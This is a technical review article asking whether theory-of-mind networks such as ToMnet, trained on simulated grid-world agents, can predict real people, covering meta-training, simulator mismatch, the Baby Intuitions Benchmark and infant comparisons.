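# Do theory-of-mind networks trained on simulated agents work on real people?

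## What a theory-of-mind network does and what transfer to people would require

A theory-of-mind network takes a few episodes of an agent's behaviour as input and predicts what the agent wants, believes or will do next. Researchers usually train these networks on simulated agents, but many of the intended uses, such as assistive robots and software that anticipates its user, involve people. How well the predictions hold for people has to be tested.

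Suppose such a network has trained on simulated shoppers. The shop is a grid of squares with four products on it, and every simulated shopper has one favourite product and takes the shortest route to it. The network then receives the movements of a real customer. She sets off towards the coffee, realises halfway that she has forgotten the milk and turns back, wanders down an aisle she has not seen before, and decides against the coffee. No simulated shopper turned back or wandered. The network still predicts her next step, as it does for any input, and it may assign that prediction a high probability.

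In psychology, *theory of mind* is the ability to attribute mental states to others. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, give the example of someone who walks to the fridge, opens it, looks inside and closes it. An onlooker infers that this person is hungry and wants something to eat. The onlooker has attributed to the person a goal (the outcome the person wants) and a belief (what the person takes to be true, here that the fridge might hold food). The other terms come from computer science. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts in them, such as a person, a robot or a program. Its policy is the rule that links each situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A reward is a number that expresses how much the agent gains from an outcome. Programmers specify the reward for simulated agents, but it is only a modelling device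 when applied to people.

In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) wants a machine theory of mind to explain why people act as they do, as well as forecast their actions. Cuzzolin thinks it is especially promising for rare, "long tail" situations with few observations. These are also the situations a simulator is most likely to leave out.

### The design of ToMnet

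*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz et al., 2018) introduced ToMnet, the usual reference point for learned observers. Earlier systems inferred goals by running a hand-written model of a roughly rational planner in reverse. ToMnet has no such built-in model and must learn regularities in how agents behave by observing them.

The simplest goal-seeking agents in that work resemble the shoppers above. Each lives in a grid of 11 by 11 squares with random walls and four coloured objects. The program draws a reward for each object so that one object holds nearly all of an agent's reward. It subtracts 0.01 for every step and 0.05 for walking into a wall, then computes the best possible route. These settings define the training population, the set of simulated agents that generates the data.

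ToMnet has three parts. The character net handles the past. It takes each earlier episode of agent *i*, a sequence of states and actions written $\tau_{ij}$, turns it into a short vector, and adds the vectors up:

$$e_{\text{char},i}=\sum_{j=1}^{N_{\text{past}}} f_\theta(\tau_{ij})$$

The sum is the character embedding, the network's summary of the agent. In the goal-seeking experiments it consisted of two or eight numbers. Because addition ignores order, a customer who switched from coffee to tea last week gets the same embedding as one who switched from tea to coffee. Rabinowitz and colleagues also assumed that nothing in an agent's internal state carries over from one episode to the next. They built their agents that way, but people carry memories from one shopping trip to the next.

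The mental-state net deals with the episode in progress. It reads everything the agent has done up to the previous step, together with the character embedding, and produces a second summary:

$$e_{\text{mental},i}=g_\phi\big(\tau_{i,0:t-1},\,e_{\text{char},i}\big)$$

The designers left this part out for agents that see the whole grid and never change their minds, because those agents can be predicted without it. They needed it for agents with a limited field of view, whose next move depends on what they have seen so far.

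The prediction net then combines both summaries with the current state $x_t$ and gives three outputs. The first is a probability for each possible next action (up, down, left, right or stay). The second is the probability, for each object, that the agent will have taken it by the end of the episode. The third is the expected state occupancy, a map of where the agent will spend the rest of the episode, with later steps weighted less. ToMnet isn't required to output the agent's reward. Its closest equivalent to a goal is the object the agent ends up taking, which rarely differs from the actual goal when the agent plans perfectly.

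### Meta-training

An ordinary predictor learns the habits of the individuals in its data. ToMnet has to do well on individuals it has never met, after a handful of episodes, so its designers used meta-training: training across many different agents, so that the network learns how to form predictions about a new one. In the notation above, with $\psi$ for the weights of the prediction net and $P_{\text{train}}$ for the training population, the objective is

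$$\min_{\theta,\phi,\psi}\ \mathbb{E}_{i\sim P_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal L_{\text{action},i}+\mathcal L_{\text{object},i}+\mathcal L_{\text{occupancy},i}\big]$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{action},i}=-\log \hat\pi\big(a_t\mid x_t,e_{\text{char},i},e_{\text{mental},i}\big)$$

The action term is large when the network gave a low probability to the step the agent really took. The object term does the same for the objects taken or left, and the occupancy term compares the predicted map with the squares the agent went on to visit. All three count equally. (A version that also predicts beliefs adds a fourth term, which requires a record of what each agent believed.)

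Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, describe the general procedure as a loop. Clear the network's memory, draw a task at random, let the task generate data, adjust the weights to reduce the prediction error, and start again. For an observer, a "task" is an agent. If the network is flexible enough and training runs to convergence, the result behaves like a Bayesian predictor, one that weighs every kind of agent in the training population by how well it fits the evidence:

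$$P(\text{next}\mid \text{history})=\sum_{\text{agents}}P(\text{next}\mid \text{history},\text{agent})\;P(\text{agent}\mid\text{history})$$

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{history})\ \propto\ P(\text{history}\mid\text{agent})\;P_{\text{train}}(\text{agent})$$

Rabinowitz and colleagues interpret their network in this way. The weights hold what the whole population has in common, and the embedding holds what the evidence adds about one individual. With no past episodes, the network predicts the behavior of a typical agent. The last factor, $P_{\text{train}}$, is the important one for transfer to people. The programmer chooses it, and the objective does not reward accurate predictions about anyone outside it.

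### Why researchers train on simulated agents

Meta-training needs a lot of data. Mao and colleagues report a calculation by the cognitive scientist Julian Jara-Ettinger that ToMnet needs 32 million samples to match the goal inference of a six-month-old infant. An infant would have to see about 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day to receive that many. The total matches the training schedule of the original experiments, which used 2 million batches of 16. No laboratory records people on that scale, but a simulator can produce another shopper with little extra work. A simulator also makes it easy to vary the people it models. In *Real-time 3D Target Inference via Biomechanical Simulation*, Moon, Liao and colleagues (2024) varied their simulated users' limb length, posture and muscle noise by changing settings, whereas a human study would have had to recruit people who differed in these ways.

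The other reason for using simulated agents is that they come with labels. A simulator records each agent's goal and belief because it used them to generate the behaviour. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026), which infers the destinations of simulated pedestrians, calls simulation a "methodological necessity" because real movement data contain no record of what anyone wanted or believed. Without that record, it argues, researchers could not tell whether a network had inferred mental states or only picked up something correlated with them. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), a network learns to recognise intentions in a cooking game, such as fetching an onion, from labels that the game supplies.

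Training a theory-of-mind network in simulation for use on people requires a program that behaves like a person. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) describe engineers asking for an up-to-date model of human behaviour in a usable format and being told that none exists. A forward model predicts behaviour from goals and beliefs, and an inverse model infers goals and beliefs from behaviour. A theory-of-mind network is an inverse model, and when it is trained on simulated behaviour it picks up the mistakes of the forward model that produced that behaviour. Ho and Griffiths also point to a trade-off among existing forward models. Assuming that people maximise expected reward gives a prediction for any new setting, but the assumption is false. A list of known human biases is closer to the truth, but it gives little guidance on which bias will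 dominate in a setting nobody has studied.

### Three tests and two measures of transfer

Reports that a network "generalises to new agents" can refer to very different tests. The least demanding uses agents that were held out of training but come from the same generator as the training agents. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained one ToMnet on 120 neural-network agents and tested it on 120 others. Both groups had the same three designs and the same four possible favourite objects, but differed in the random seeds used in the agents' own training. Each group contained only 30 separately trained agents, which the experimenters turned into 120 by swapping the colours of the objects. Doering and colleagues gave their held-out pedestrians newly drawn preferences. Once the whole path was visible, their network named the right destination in 55.6% of new episodes from familiar agents and 56.9% of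 episodes from held-out ones. Similar accuracy on both groups shows that the network has not memorised individuals, but reveals little about how well it would predict real people who behave in ways the generator does not produce.

A harder test uses out-of-population agents, which are artificial agents that behave in ways the training generator rarely or never produces. ToMnet's predictions, for instance, got worse when it was trained on near-deterministic agents and tested on erratic ones. Such tests are easy to run, and the experimenter still has every label. The experimenter also chooses how the new agents differ, usually changing one thing at a time. People differ from simulated agents in many ways at once, and nobody has a complete list of them, so a network can pass every artificial test and still fail on people.

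Tests on people call for two separate measures. Write $A(X\to Y)$ for the accuracy of a network that trained on X and faces Y. Then

$$\text{sim-to-human drop}=A(\text{sim}\to\text{sim})-A(\text{sim}\to\text{people})$$

$$\text{shortfall against human training}=A(\text{people}\to\text{people})-A(\text{sim}\to\text{people})$$

where $A(\text{sim}\to\text{sim})$ refers to held-out agents, and the human-trained network has the same design and faces people it did not train on. Some invented figures show why both are necessary. Let a network score 90% on held-out simulated shoppers and 65% on real ones, a drop of 25 points. If the same network trained on human data reaches 67%, the shortfall is 2 points: people are simply less predictable than the simulated shoppers, and a better simulator would gain almost nothing. If human training gives 85%, the shortfall is 20 points, and most of the loss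 is the simulator's fault.

The shortfall depends on how much human data the comparison network received, and it is negative when the network trained on simulation does better. In the pointing task of Moon and colleagues, a network trained on recordings of people needed data from at least seven users, with 250 trials each, to match the one trained on simulation alone. A shortfall reported without the size of the human data set therefore means little. The drop mixes the effect of changing the agent with the effect of changing the task if the human participants also face a different screen, grid or amount of information.

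### Frequency mismatch and structural mismatch

If a network does badly on people, the remedy depends on what the generator got wrong. Statisticians who train networks on simulated data for other sciences already distinguish the main possibilities. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) separates a simulator that cannot represent the true mechanism from one that can but whose settings give the true case too little weight.

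The second of these is a frequency mismatch, in which the generator can produce the person's behaviour but makes it too rare or too common. For example, one shopper in a hundred might be in a hurry in the simulator, compared with half the customers in the real shop. Hurried shoppers take the nearest product on 90% of visits, and other shoppers do so on 30%. After one visit on which a customer takes the nearest product, an ideal Bayesian observer using the simulator's proportions puts the chance that she is in a hurry at 3%, but the correct figure is 75%. After five such visits, the observer's estimate is 71%. More evidence reduces the error, but slowly, and Rabinowitz and colleagues never gave their network more than ten past episodes. Correcting the proportions in the generator removes the problem.

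In a structural mismatch, the person decides in a way that no setting of the generator reproduces. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives an example on a grid of restaurants. A diner takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café, but passes a donut store just before she arrives and goes in there instead. Her route is wrong for either goal, because there was a nearer branch of the donut store and she stopped before reaching the café. The route makes sense if she discounts the future hyperbolically, meaning that a reward becomes disproportionately attractive when it is close, and does not foresee this about herself. A generator whose agents all plan perfectly will never produce this route, whatever rewards it draws.

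Random error makes this distinction less clear. If simulated agents sometimes slip, a series of slips can produce any path, so the donut episode has a small but positive probability. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) avoids this problem by defining a simulator as misspecified when no parameter value $\theta$ makes its whole distribution of data, $p(x\mid\theta)$, equal to the real one. For one diner, the test is whether some setting reproduces her pattern over many visits. Random slips would be scattered over the grid, so they would not reproduce her tendency to give in at the same door again and again.

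In the Bayesian formula, a kind of agent with $P_{\text{train}}=0$ keeps probability zero however long the history grows. An ideal observer will therefore settle on whichever simulated agent most resembles the diner, however many of her episodes it sees. Genewein and colleagues conclude that examples alone can steer a trained network towards a task that its training covered, but a substantially new task may require a change to the weights. For an observer, that means adding people like the diner to the generator, or fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data from people. Genewein and colleagues add that training can cover a case that never came up. For example, a network trained on coins drawn from the full range of biases can handle a bias it happened not to see.

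Real networks may do worse than the ideal observer. According to *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which documents a software package for this kind of inference, a network given data unlike its simulations can drift from the Bayesian answer towards one that reflects its training distribution and built-in tendencies. The result may look normal. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* gives the example of a flood model calibrated on ordinary storms, which can underestimate the surge from an extreme storm with full confidence. BayesFlow includes a check that would also apply to observers. It compares the network's internal summary of the real data with its summaries of simulated data, and raises an alarm if the real one lies far outside them. But a character embedding has only two or eight numbers, so an unusual person could easily land among the ordinary agents.

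### Scoring predictions about people

Both measures require knowing how accurate the network is on people, which means checking its predictions against correct answers. A person's next action can be observed a moment later, but their goal may never be known, and more observation does not necessarily help.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a strong version of this. It describes a person by a reward *R* and a planner *p*, the process that turns the reward into a policy, so that $p(R)=\pi$. An observer sees at most the policy $\pi$, and for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. A customer who buys coffee every morning may want coffee and act sensibly, want to avoid coffee and always do the opposite of what she wants, or want nothing and act by rote. All three accounts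 predict the same purchases, however long she is observed. Preferring simple explanations does not favor the sensible account, because the perverse one is about equally simple and the rote one is simpler. Inferring what people want therefore also requires an assumption from outside the data about how their choices relate to what they want.

Inferring people's reward from their behaviour is difficult even if we rule out implausible planners. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that when agents discount the future as people seem to, their behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about their reward to identify the best policy for them. This problem doesn't arise in a simulation, because the programmer wrote both the planner and the reward.

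Experimenters have found several partial solutions to this problem. One is to assign the goal. Moon and colleagues told participants which target to select, so each movement came with a reliable label. This works for short tasks with a definite end, but it removes much of what makes the real shopper's goals hard to infer, because a participant who has been given an instruction doesn't have to work out what she wants.

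Researchers can also score a network only on the actions it predicts, not on the goals it infers. Any recording of behaviour is then usable, and the network is easy to compare with one trained on people. But Evans and colleagues give the example of a person who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. A network that predicts each cigarette perfectly may still be wrong about what the person values, and no score based on actions will show this error.

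Asking people is the obvious alternative. Rabinowitz and colleagues note that humans have privileged access to some of their own mental states, but that their reports may be biased and noisy. Self-reports are still useful because they can reveal things like the smoker's regret, which doesn't appear in the record of purchases. Evans and colleagues instead asked other people to explain the diner's route, and these judges favoured the explanation that she had given in to temptation. If a network agrees with such judges, its inferences match those of onlookers, who can also be wrong.

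The last approach is to act on the inference and measure whether it helped. Participants in Moon and colleagues' study made 71% fewer selection errors and finished 35% faster with the network's assistance than without any aid. Such results matter most to users, but they measure the inference and the assistance together. The network identified the target about as accurately as a simple rule of thumb. Its advantage over the rule came from its confidence estimates, which the system used to determine when to step in.

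Outside the laboratory, researchers usually haven't assigned people a goal and can't ask them what their goals are, so Doering and colleagues suggest using natural experiments. For example, if a transport operator announces at a known time that a station has closed, travellers who have heard the news should change their routes, and a network that has modelled them correctly should predict the change.

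## Observers tested on artificial agents unlike those they were trained on

Tests on artificial agents from outside the training population measure how fast a network's predictions get worse when the agents change, and whether further observation corrects them. These tests cannot establish that the network works on people.

### New agents from the same generator

Rabinowitz and colleagues tested ToMnet on three populations of agents. The simplest agents acted at random, each choosing among five actions with fixed probabilities regardless of the grid around it. The researchers drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of probabilities that add up to one. Its concentration parameter $\alpha$ controls how uneven the probabilities are. At $\alpha=0.01$ nearly every agent repeats one action almost all the time, while at $\alpha=3$ most agents mix all five.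 Rabinowitz and colleagues call the agents drawn with one value of $\alpha$ a species. They trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents from each species, showed it up to ten single actions by a new agent, and had it predict the next one. Its predictions came close to those of an ideal Bayesian observer with the same $\alpha$.

A richer test used goal-seeking planners, which take the best route to a favourite object. Given one full episode of an agent's behaviour, ToMnet broadly predicted what the agent would do in a new grid. When it was given only one action from each past episode, its predictions improved with more episodes. Its two-number character embeddings also grouped the agents by favourite object, even when it was trained only to predict the next action.

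Rabinowitz and colleagues then raised the penalty for each step from 0.01 to 0.5 for one planner in five, so that these agents usually took the nearest object. A single episode gave ToMnet good evidence of which type an agent was. If the agent had taken a long path to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would choose orange from every starting square in the new grid. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would do so again. How cautiously an observer should interpret a choice of the nearest object depends on how common high-penalty agents are, and the programmers chose the proportion of one in five.

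The most complex agents were neural networks that had learned to navigate by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Some were blind, some saw nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. The held-out agents differed from the training agents only in their random seeds. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained agents from 33 seeds per condition, kept the 20 with the highest average reward, and split those at random into training and test groups. This narrowed the range further by excluding the weakest learners, whose behaviour was probably the oddest.

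ToMnet predicted the actions of held-out agents almost as well as those of agents from training, with losses of 0.73 and 0.72 respectively. At a loss of 0.73, it typically gave the right action a probability of 48%, compared with 20% for uniform guessing. Without the character net, the loss on held-out agents was 0.98. When the experimenters gave ToMnet a different agent's character embedding, the loss rose to 1.69, slightly worse than the 1.61 of uniform guessing.

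The network's embeddings also revealed a regularity that its designers had not noticed. After they added a penalty that forced the embeddings to be compact, the agents with sight but no memory split into two clusters, one that followed walls clockwise and one that followed them anticlockwise. A learned observer can therefore pick up habits that nobody deliberately wrote into the simulator, if the simulated agents have them.

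These experiments do not support Mao and colleagues' claim that ToMnet generalises well to a species of agent it has never seen. The new random agents came from the same Dirichlet distribution as the training agents, the new planners' rewards came from the same distribution as before, and the new learners had the same three designs. When Rabinowitz and colleagues tested ToMnet on a different species, its predictions got worse.

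### What a change of species costs

In the species-swap test, a ToMnet trained on random agents with one value of $\alpha$ had to predict agents with another. Rabinowitz and colleagues published the results as a plot next to the errors of an ideal Bayesian observer, which are easy to work out by hand. After $n$ observed actions, of which $n_a$ were action $a$, the ideal observer's probability for $a$ is

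$$P(a\mid\text{history})=\frac{n_a+\alpha}{n+5\alpha}$$

Suppose that the observer trained on near-deterministic agents ($\alpha=0.01$) and has seen a new agent move left once. It gives 1.01/1.05 = 0.96 to another move left and just under 0.01 to each of the other four actions. If the agent really belongs to the erratic species ($\alpha=3$), the right figure for another move left is 4/16 = 0.25, and for each of the others 3/16 = 0.19. Three times out of four, the agent does something to which the observer gave less than 1%. The expected loss, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), is

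$$-0.25\ln\frac{1.01}{1.05}-0.75\ln\frac{0.01}{1.05}\approx 3.50$$

An observer with the right prior would have a loss of 1.60, barely better than the 1.61 from uniform guessing, so one observation of an erratic agent gives almost no information about how it will act. The observer trained on a different kind of agent predicts as if that observation were nearly conclusive.

The opposite swap does less harm. An observer trained on erratic agents and tested on near-deterministic ones has a loss of 1.40, which is well above the achievable 0.21 but still better than guessing. In this example, training on agents that are too erratic is safer than training on agents that are too predictable.

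The swap produces a frequency mismatch because both species can generate every set of action probabilities and differ only in how often they generate each one. Further observation therefore eventually corrects the error. The table gives the ideal observer's expected loss on erratic agents.

| Actions observed | Trained on near-deterministic agents | Trained on erratic agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 1.60 |
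| 10 | 2.02 | 1.56 |
| 100 | 1.51 | 1.50 |

After ten observations, the most ToMnet ever received, the mistrained observer still predicts worse than it would by guessing. After a hundred, the difference is negligible. A real network that never trained on such long histories might not use them as well.

Changing the training population works faster. If half the training agents come from each species, one move left gives the observer no evidence about the species, since a first move left is equally likely under both. The observer therefore averages the two predictions and assigns a probability of 0.61 to another move left. Its expected loss at this point is 1.86 instead of 3.50 on erratic agents, but somewhat higher on near-deterministic ones, at 0.57 instead of 0.21. If the next move is anything other than left, the probability that the agent is erratic rises from 50% to 95%. Rabinowitz and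 colleagues trained a ToMnet on both species together, and it learned to make inferences about the species as well as the individual.

Neither remedy works for an agent that no fixed set of action probabilities can describe, such as one that strictly alternates between left and right. The ideal observer for these species uses only the number of times each action has occurred, so it settles on 50% for each direction no matter how long it watches. Its loss approaches 0.69 per step, although anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every move. Adding more Dirichlet species to the training population would not help, because all of their agents choose actions with fixed probabilities.

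Some structural mismatches hardly matter. If an agent repeats its last move 55% of the time, an observer that ignores the order of moves loses only about 0.005 nats per step compared with one that uses the rule. People deviate from every simulated agent, but how much this worsens an observer's predictions depends on how predictable the deviations are, which has to be measured from human data.

### Training on too little variety

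Training on a mixed population helps only if the trainers can present all the agent types at once. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution*, considered this unrealistic and trained ToMnet on one type at a time. Their agents fetched a key and took it to a door of their favourite colour. Some wandered at random until they found what they needed, while others guessed where it was and went to check. The agents also differed in how far they could see. The researchers trained ToMnet for 30,000 steps on each combination of search strategy and visual range, without returning to earlier ones. ToMnet had to predict the agent's next action and identify whether it currently intended to find something, go to it or pick it up.

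| Order of training | Intention, random searchers | Intention, guessers | Action, random searchers | Action, guessers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types mixed | 88% | 76% | 39% | 60% |
| Guessers, then random searchers | 53% | 53% | 38% | 54% |
| Random searchers, then guessers | 37% | 47% | 32% | 50% |

Forgetting probably explains part of the drop, since networks trained in sequence tend to lose what they learned first. But it can't easily explain all of it, because accuracy on the random searchers fell by 35 points even when the network was trained on them last. Nguyen and colleagues also tried a different design, in which an agent's past behaviour sets some of the prediction network's weights. This raised the lowest intention score from 37% to 47%, a much smaller gain than mixing the population produced.

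Action scores alone can mislead, which matters for tests on people because they usually provide no other score. When the random searchers came last, ToMnet lost 35 points on their intentions but less than two on their actions. An experimenter who had only the action score would conclude that the narrower training had done little damage.

A network can also reach high accuracy by learning a rule that holds only in its training cases. *Standoff*, by Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, adapts an animal experiment in which a player chooses between boxes that hold a large and a small treat. A dominant opponent, when present, goes for the best treat it knows about and wins any contest, so the player's best choice depends on what the opponent has seen. A small network with no theory-of-mind components scored at least 97% on the kinds of trial it had trained on. It did badly on new kinds, except where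 the choices it had learned were still correct. For instance, a network trained without an opponent had only needed to choose the larger treat.

### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

ToMnet's designers trained and tested it on episodes from the same distribution. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) objected in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* that this makes it hard to tell how abstract the network's knowledge is. Their benchmark borrows from research on infants, who look longer at events that violate their expectations. It consists of short animations of simple shapes moving around a 10 by 10 grid, seen from above. Each episode begins with eight familiarisation videos, in which an agent behaves consistently, and ends with a test video that has an expected and an unexpected version.

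In one task, eight videos show an agent with two objects. The agent goes to the same object each time, and that object stays in roughly the same place. The two objects then trade places. In the expected version, the agent follows its preferred object to the new location. In the unexpected version, it repeats its old route and arrives at the other object. The unexpected version looks more like the earlier videos, so a network that only matches images will get the answer wrong. A network passes if its largest prediction error is greater for the unexpected version, and chance accuracy is 50%.

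The training videos contain the ingredients of the tests in a simpler form. There are 28,000 training episodes, all with expected endings:

- 10,000 in which an agent crosses the grid to a single object;
- 10,000 in which it repeatedly chooses the same one of two objects right beside it;
- 4,000 in which another agent takes its place partway through;
- 4,000 in which it uses a key to remove a barrier around itself.

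The tests combine these ingredients. An agent might, for example, have to cross the grid to reach the one it prefers of two objects.

All the agents are artificial, in both training and testing. The benchmark therefore measures how well a network generalises to new artificial behaviour and how closely it agrees with human observers, but not how well it predicts what people do.

Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks modelled on ToMnet. Two predicted the agent's next action, one from an unordered sample of its past steps and the other from the steps in order. The third predicted the next frame of the video. All three learned the training tasks. In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022), Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues later ran a hand-written model on the same tests. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ranked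 correctly.

| What the observer should predict | Actions, unordered | Actions, in order | Video frames | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent prefers an object, not a place | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 99.7 |
| A new agent may have other preferences | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 99.2 |
| An agent may take the other object if its favourite is walled off | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 99.7 |
| An efficient agent takes the short path when an obstacle goes or moves | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 | 94.9 |
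| The same, with both paths taking equal time | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 97.2 |
| Detours are surprising only from an agent that used to be efficient | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 96.6 |
| An agent ignores the key if there is no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| An agent ignores the key if the barrier is not in the way | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 97.0 |
| An agent fetches the key only when the barrier blocks its goal | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 | 99.7 |

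The network with the unordered sample scored far below chance on preferences because it predicted that the agent would return to the same place. The two recurrent networks, which read the steps in order, mostly predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, whatever it had chosen before. Both results are odd, since the training set includes 10,000 episodes about preferences. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the recurrent networks failed because the objects were farther away in the tests. In training, the objects lay next to the agent, so the familiarisation videos were short, and the networks may have coped badly with longer ones. The barrier differs in a similar way, surrounding the agent in training and the object in the tests.

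These agents want the same sorts of things as the agents in training, but they act in a different situation, which is the main change. Similarly, a network trained on simulated shoppers might fail in a real shop with longer aisles, even if the real customers behaved exactly like the simulated ones. An experimenter who moved straight from the simulator to the shop could easily attribute the failure to the customers' behavior instead of the longer aisles.

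The test with inefficient agents is closer to the problem of predicting real people. None of the four training tasks includes an agent that takes needless detours, so this kind of agent was new to the networks. Two of the networks scored close to chance. After eight consecutive videos of the agent taking detours, they still predicted efficient movement as strongly as they did for an agent that had always been efficient. Those eight videos did not outweigh the roughly 22,000 episodes used for training.

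Some of the errors may come from difficulty interpreting the videos. Gandhi and colleagues also trained and tested the frame-predicting network on three-dimensional versions of the same scenes, and its score on the short-path test fell from 99.2% to 66.3%, although the agents behaved as before. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of predicting movement in depth. A second benchmark, *AGENT* (2021), removed much of the work of interpreting video. Its version of ToMnet, called ToMnet-G, receives a list of the agents, objects and obstacles with their positions and colours, so it does not have to find them in an image. Michelson and colleagues conclude from the results on both benchmarks that ToMnet's architecture is not sufficient when test cases come from a new distribution. All of these were small networks from 2021, trained only on the benchmarks' own material, so their scores can't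 be applied to today's large models.

### Infants and networks on the same videos

The benchmark's expected answers came from earlier infant studies, most of which used richer displays, such as hands reaching for toys. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed the new animations to 11-month-olds over video calls while the infants' parents kept their eyes closed. The first experiment tested 26 infants on two tasks, with 24 sessions per task. The second, preregistered experiment tested 58 infants on six tasks, with 47 to 49 infants contributing to each. The researchers also showed the same videos to five separately trained copies of each of the three types of network. The table gives the infants' results from the second experiment.

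| Task | Did infants look longer at the unexpected version? | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred object | Yes (p = .049) | One type predicted a preferred place, the others predicted neither |
| New agent | No (p = .071, in the other direction) | No difference |
| Favourite walled off | No (p = .891) | The frame predictor showed a difference, probably for unrelated reasons |
| Efficient agent | Yes (p = .008) | Yes, more strongly than infants |
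| Inefficient agent | No (p = .119) | No |
| Unneeded key | No (p = .853) | Yes, but only when there was no barrier on screen |

The two positive results also appeared in the first experiment (p = .040 and p = .016), which makes them more credible than the p = .049 alone would. The infants were clearly better than the networks at linking a preference to an object, though they had seen only eight videos per task and no training set.

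The rest of the comparison between infants and networks is less clear. Stojnić and colleagues argue that infants expect even a formerly inefficient agent to be efficient in new surroundings, and that the networks lack this default. They cite the lack of a significant difference between the infants' responses to the efficient and inefficient agents (p = .484). But the infants' surprise at the inefficient agent was not significant either, and a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence of no difference. The infants may also have failed some tasks for incidental reasons. For example, in one task a new agent appeared only in the expected version, and its novelty may have held their attention.

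Stojnić and colleagues also computed how far each network's pattern of surprise was from the infants' across all six tasks. The distances were 0.30, 0.32 and 0.49. A dummy observer that never registered surprise was closer, at 0.14, partly because the infants showed no reliable surprise in four of the tasks.

### A hand-written model of the agent

The Bayesian model that came close to a perfect score did not learn its picture of agents from videos. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote that picture down. Each agent has a set of preferences over objects, and an efficiency $\beta$ that governs how directly it moves. In a state $s$, the agent takes action $a$ with probability

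$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a')\big)}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is minus the total cost of reaching the goal if the agent starts with that action. If there are two possible moves and one costs two steps more than the other, an agent with $\beta=0$ picks the better one half the time, and an agent with $\beta=1$ picks it 88% of the time. As $\beta$ grows, the agent approaches perfect efficiency.

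The model starts with a probability distribution over preferences and one over $\beta$, and updates both after every familiarisation video. Eight videos of detours lower its estimate of $\beta$, so a ninth detour is no longer surprising. Its three measures of surprise are how much its estimate of the agent's goal shifts during the test video, how much its estimate of $\beta$ shifts, and how improbable the movement was under any explanation. Small classifiers tuned on synthetic examples turn these measures into one plausibility score.

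The comparison with the networks was uneven because the model received the exact positions of all shapes, and its designers had programmed in the rules for moving, blocking and unlocking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that a variant inferring the positions from three-dimensional images did about as well on a related version of the benchmark. They acknowledge that such models take more work to build, and that this work increases as environments become more realistic and goals more complex.

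Still, it succeeded with inefficient agents because its designers had included such agents in the range of possibilities, which the makers of the training videos had not done. A simulator that drew $\beta$ at random for each training agent would have given the networks examples to learn from. Nobody in these studies tried that, so we don't know how much of the gap it would have closed.

The model's scores should not be taken as evidence that it would do well on people, for two reasons. First, the scores measure agreement with the answer key, and the 11-month-olds showed the keyed response in only two of six tasks. Second, a low $\beta$ stands for random slips, so no value of $\beta$ reproduces a consistent weakness like that of the diner at the donut store. Because the model is written by hand, its assumptions are easy to see and change, but a structural mismatch remains until someone changes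 them.

### The missing test on people

No published study appears to have tested whether a ToMnet trained on simulated agents can predict recorded human movements without further training. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested theirs only on artificial agents and left the comparison with human judgements to future work. *Cognitive Machine Theory of Mind* describes an observer built on a psychological theory of how people decide from remembered experience. That observer also predicted the behaviour of random and reinforcement-learning agents, and the paper discusses human theory of mind only as a potential application.

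The closest case is ToMnet+, which Mao and colleagues describe as inferring an agent's social ties from its movements towards others. Its designers tested it on a grid game played by people, but they trained a separate network on each player's own games, so nothing learned from simulated agents carried over to people.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. People could play in ToMnet's own 11 by 11 grids, earning points for objects that match the simulated agents' rewards, which would provide a goal label for every episode. A network trained only on simulated planners would then predict the players' moves. The sim-to-human drop would be the difference between its results on held-out planners and its results on these players. Comparing it with a second network of the same design, trained on other players, would show how much worse it predicts people than a network trained on human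 data.

The Dirichlet example suggests also giving both networks long histories. If people are only more erratic than the planners, the simulation-trained network's loss should approach that of the human-trained one as the number of past episodes grows, provided it was trained on histories of that length. If its loss levels off at a higher value, people are doing something that the planners never do. Good results would be only a first step towards predicting people outside the game, such as the customer who has forgotten the milk, because the players would still have an assigned goal and a full view of the grid.

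## Inferring beliefs as well as goals

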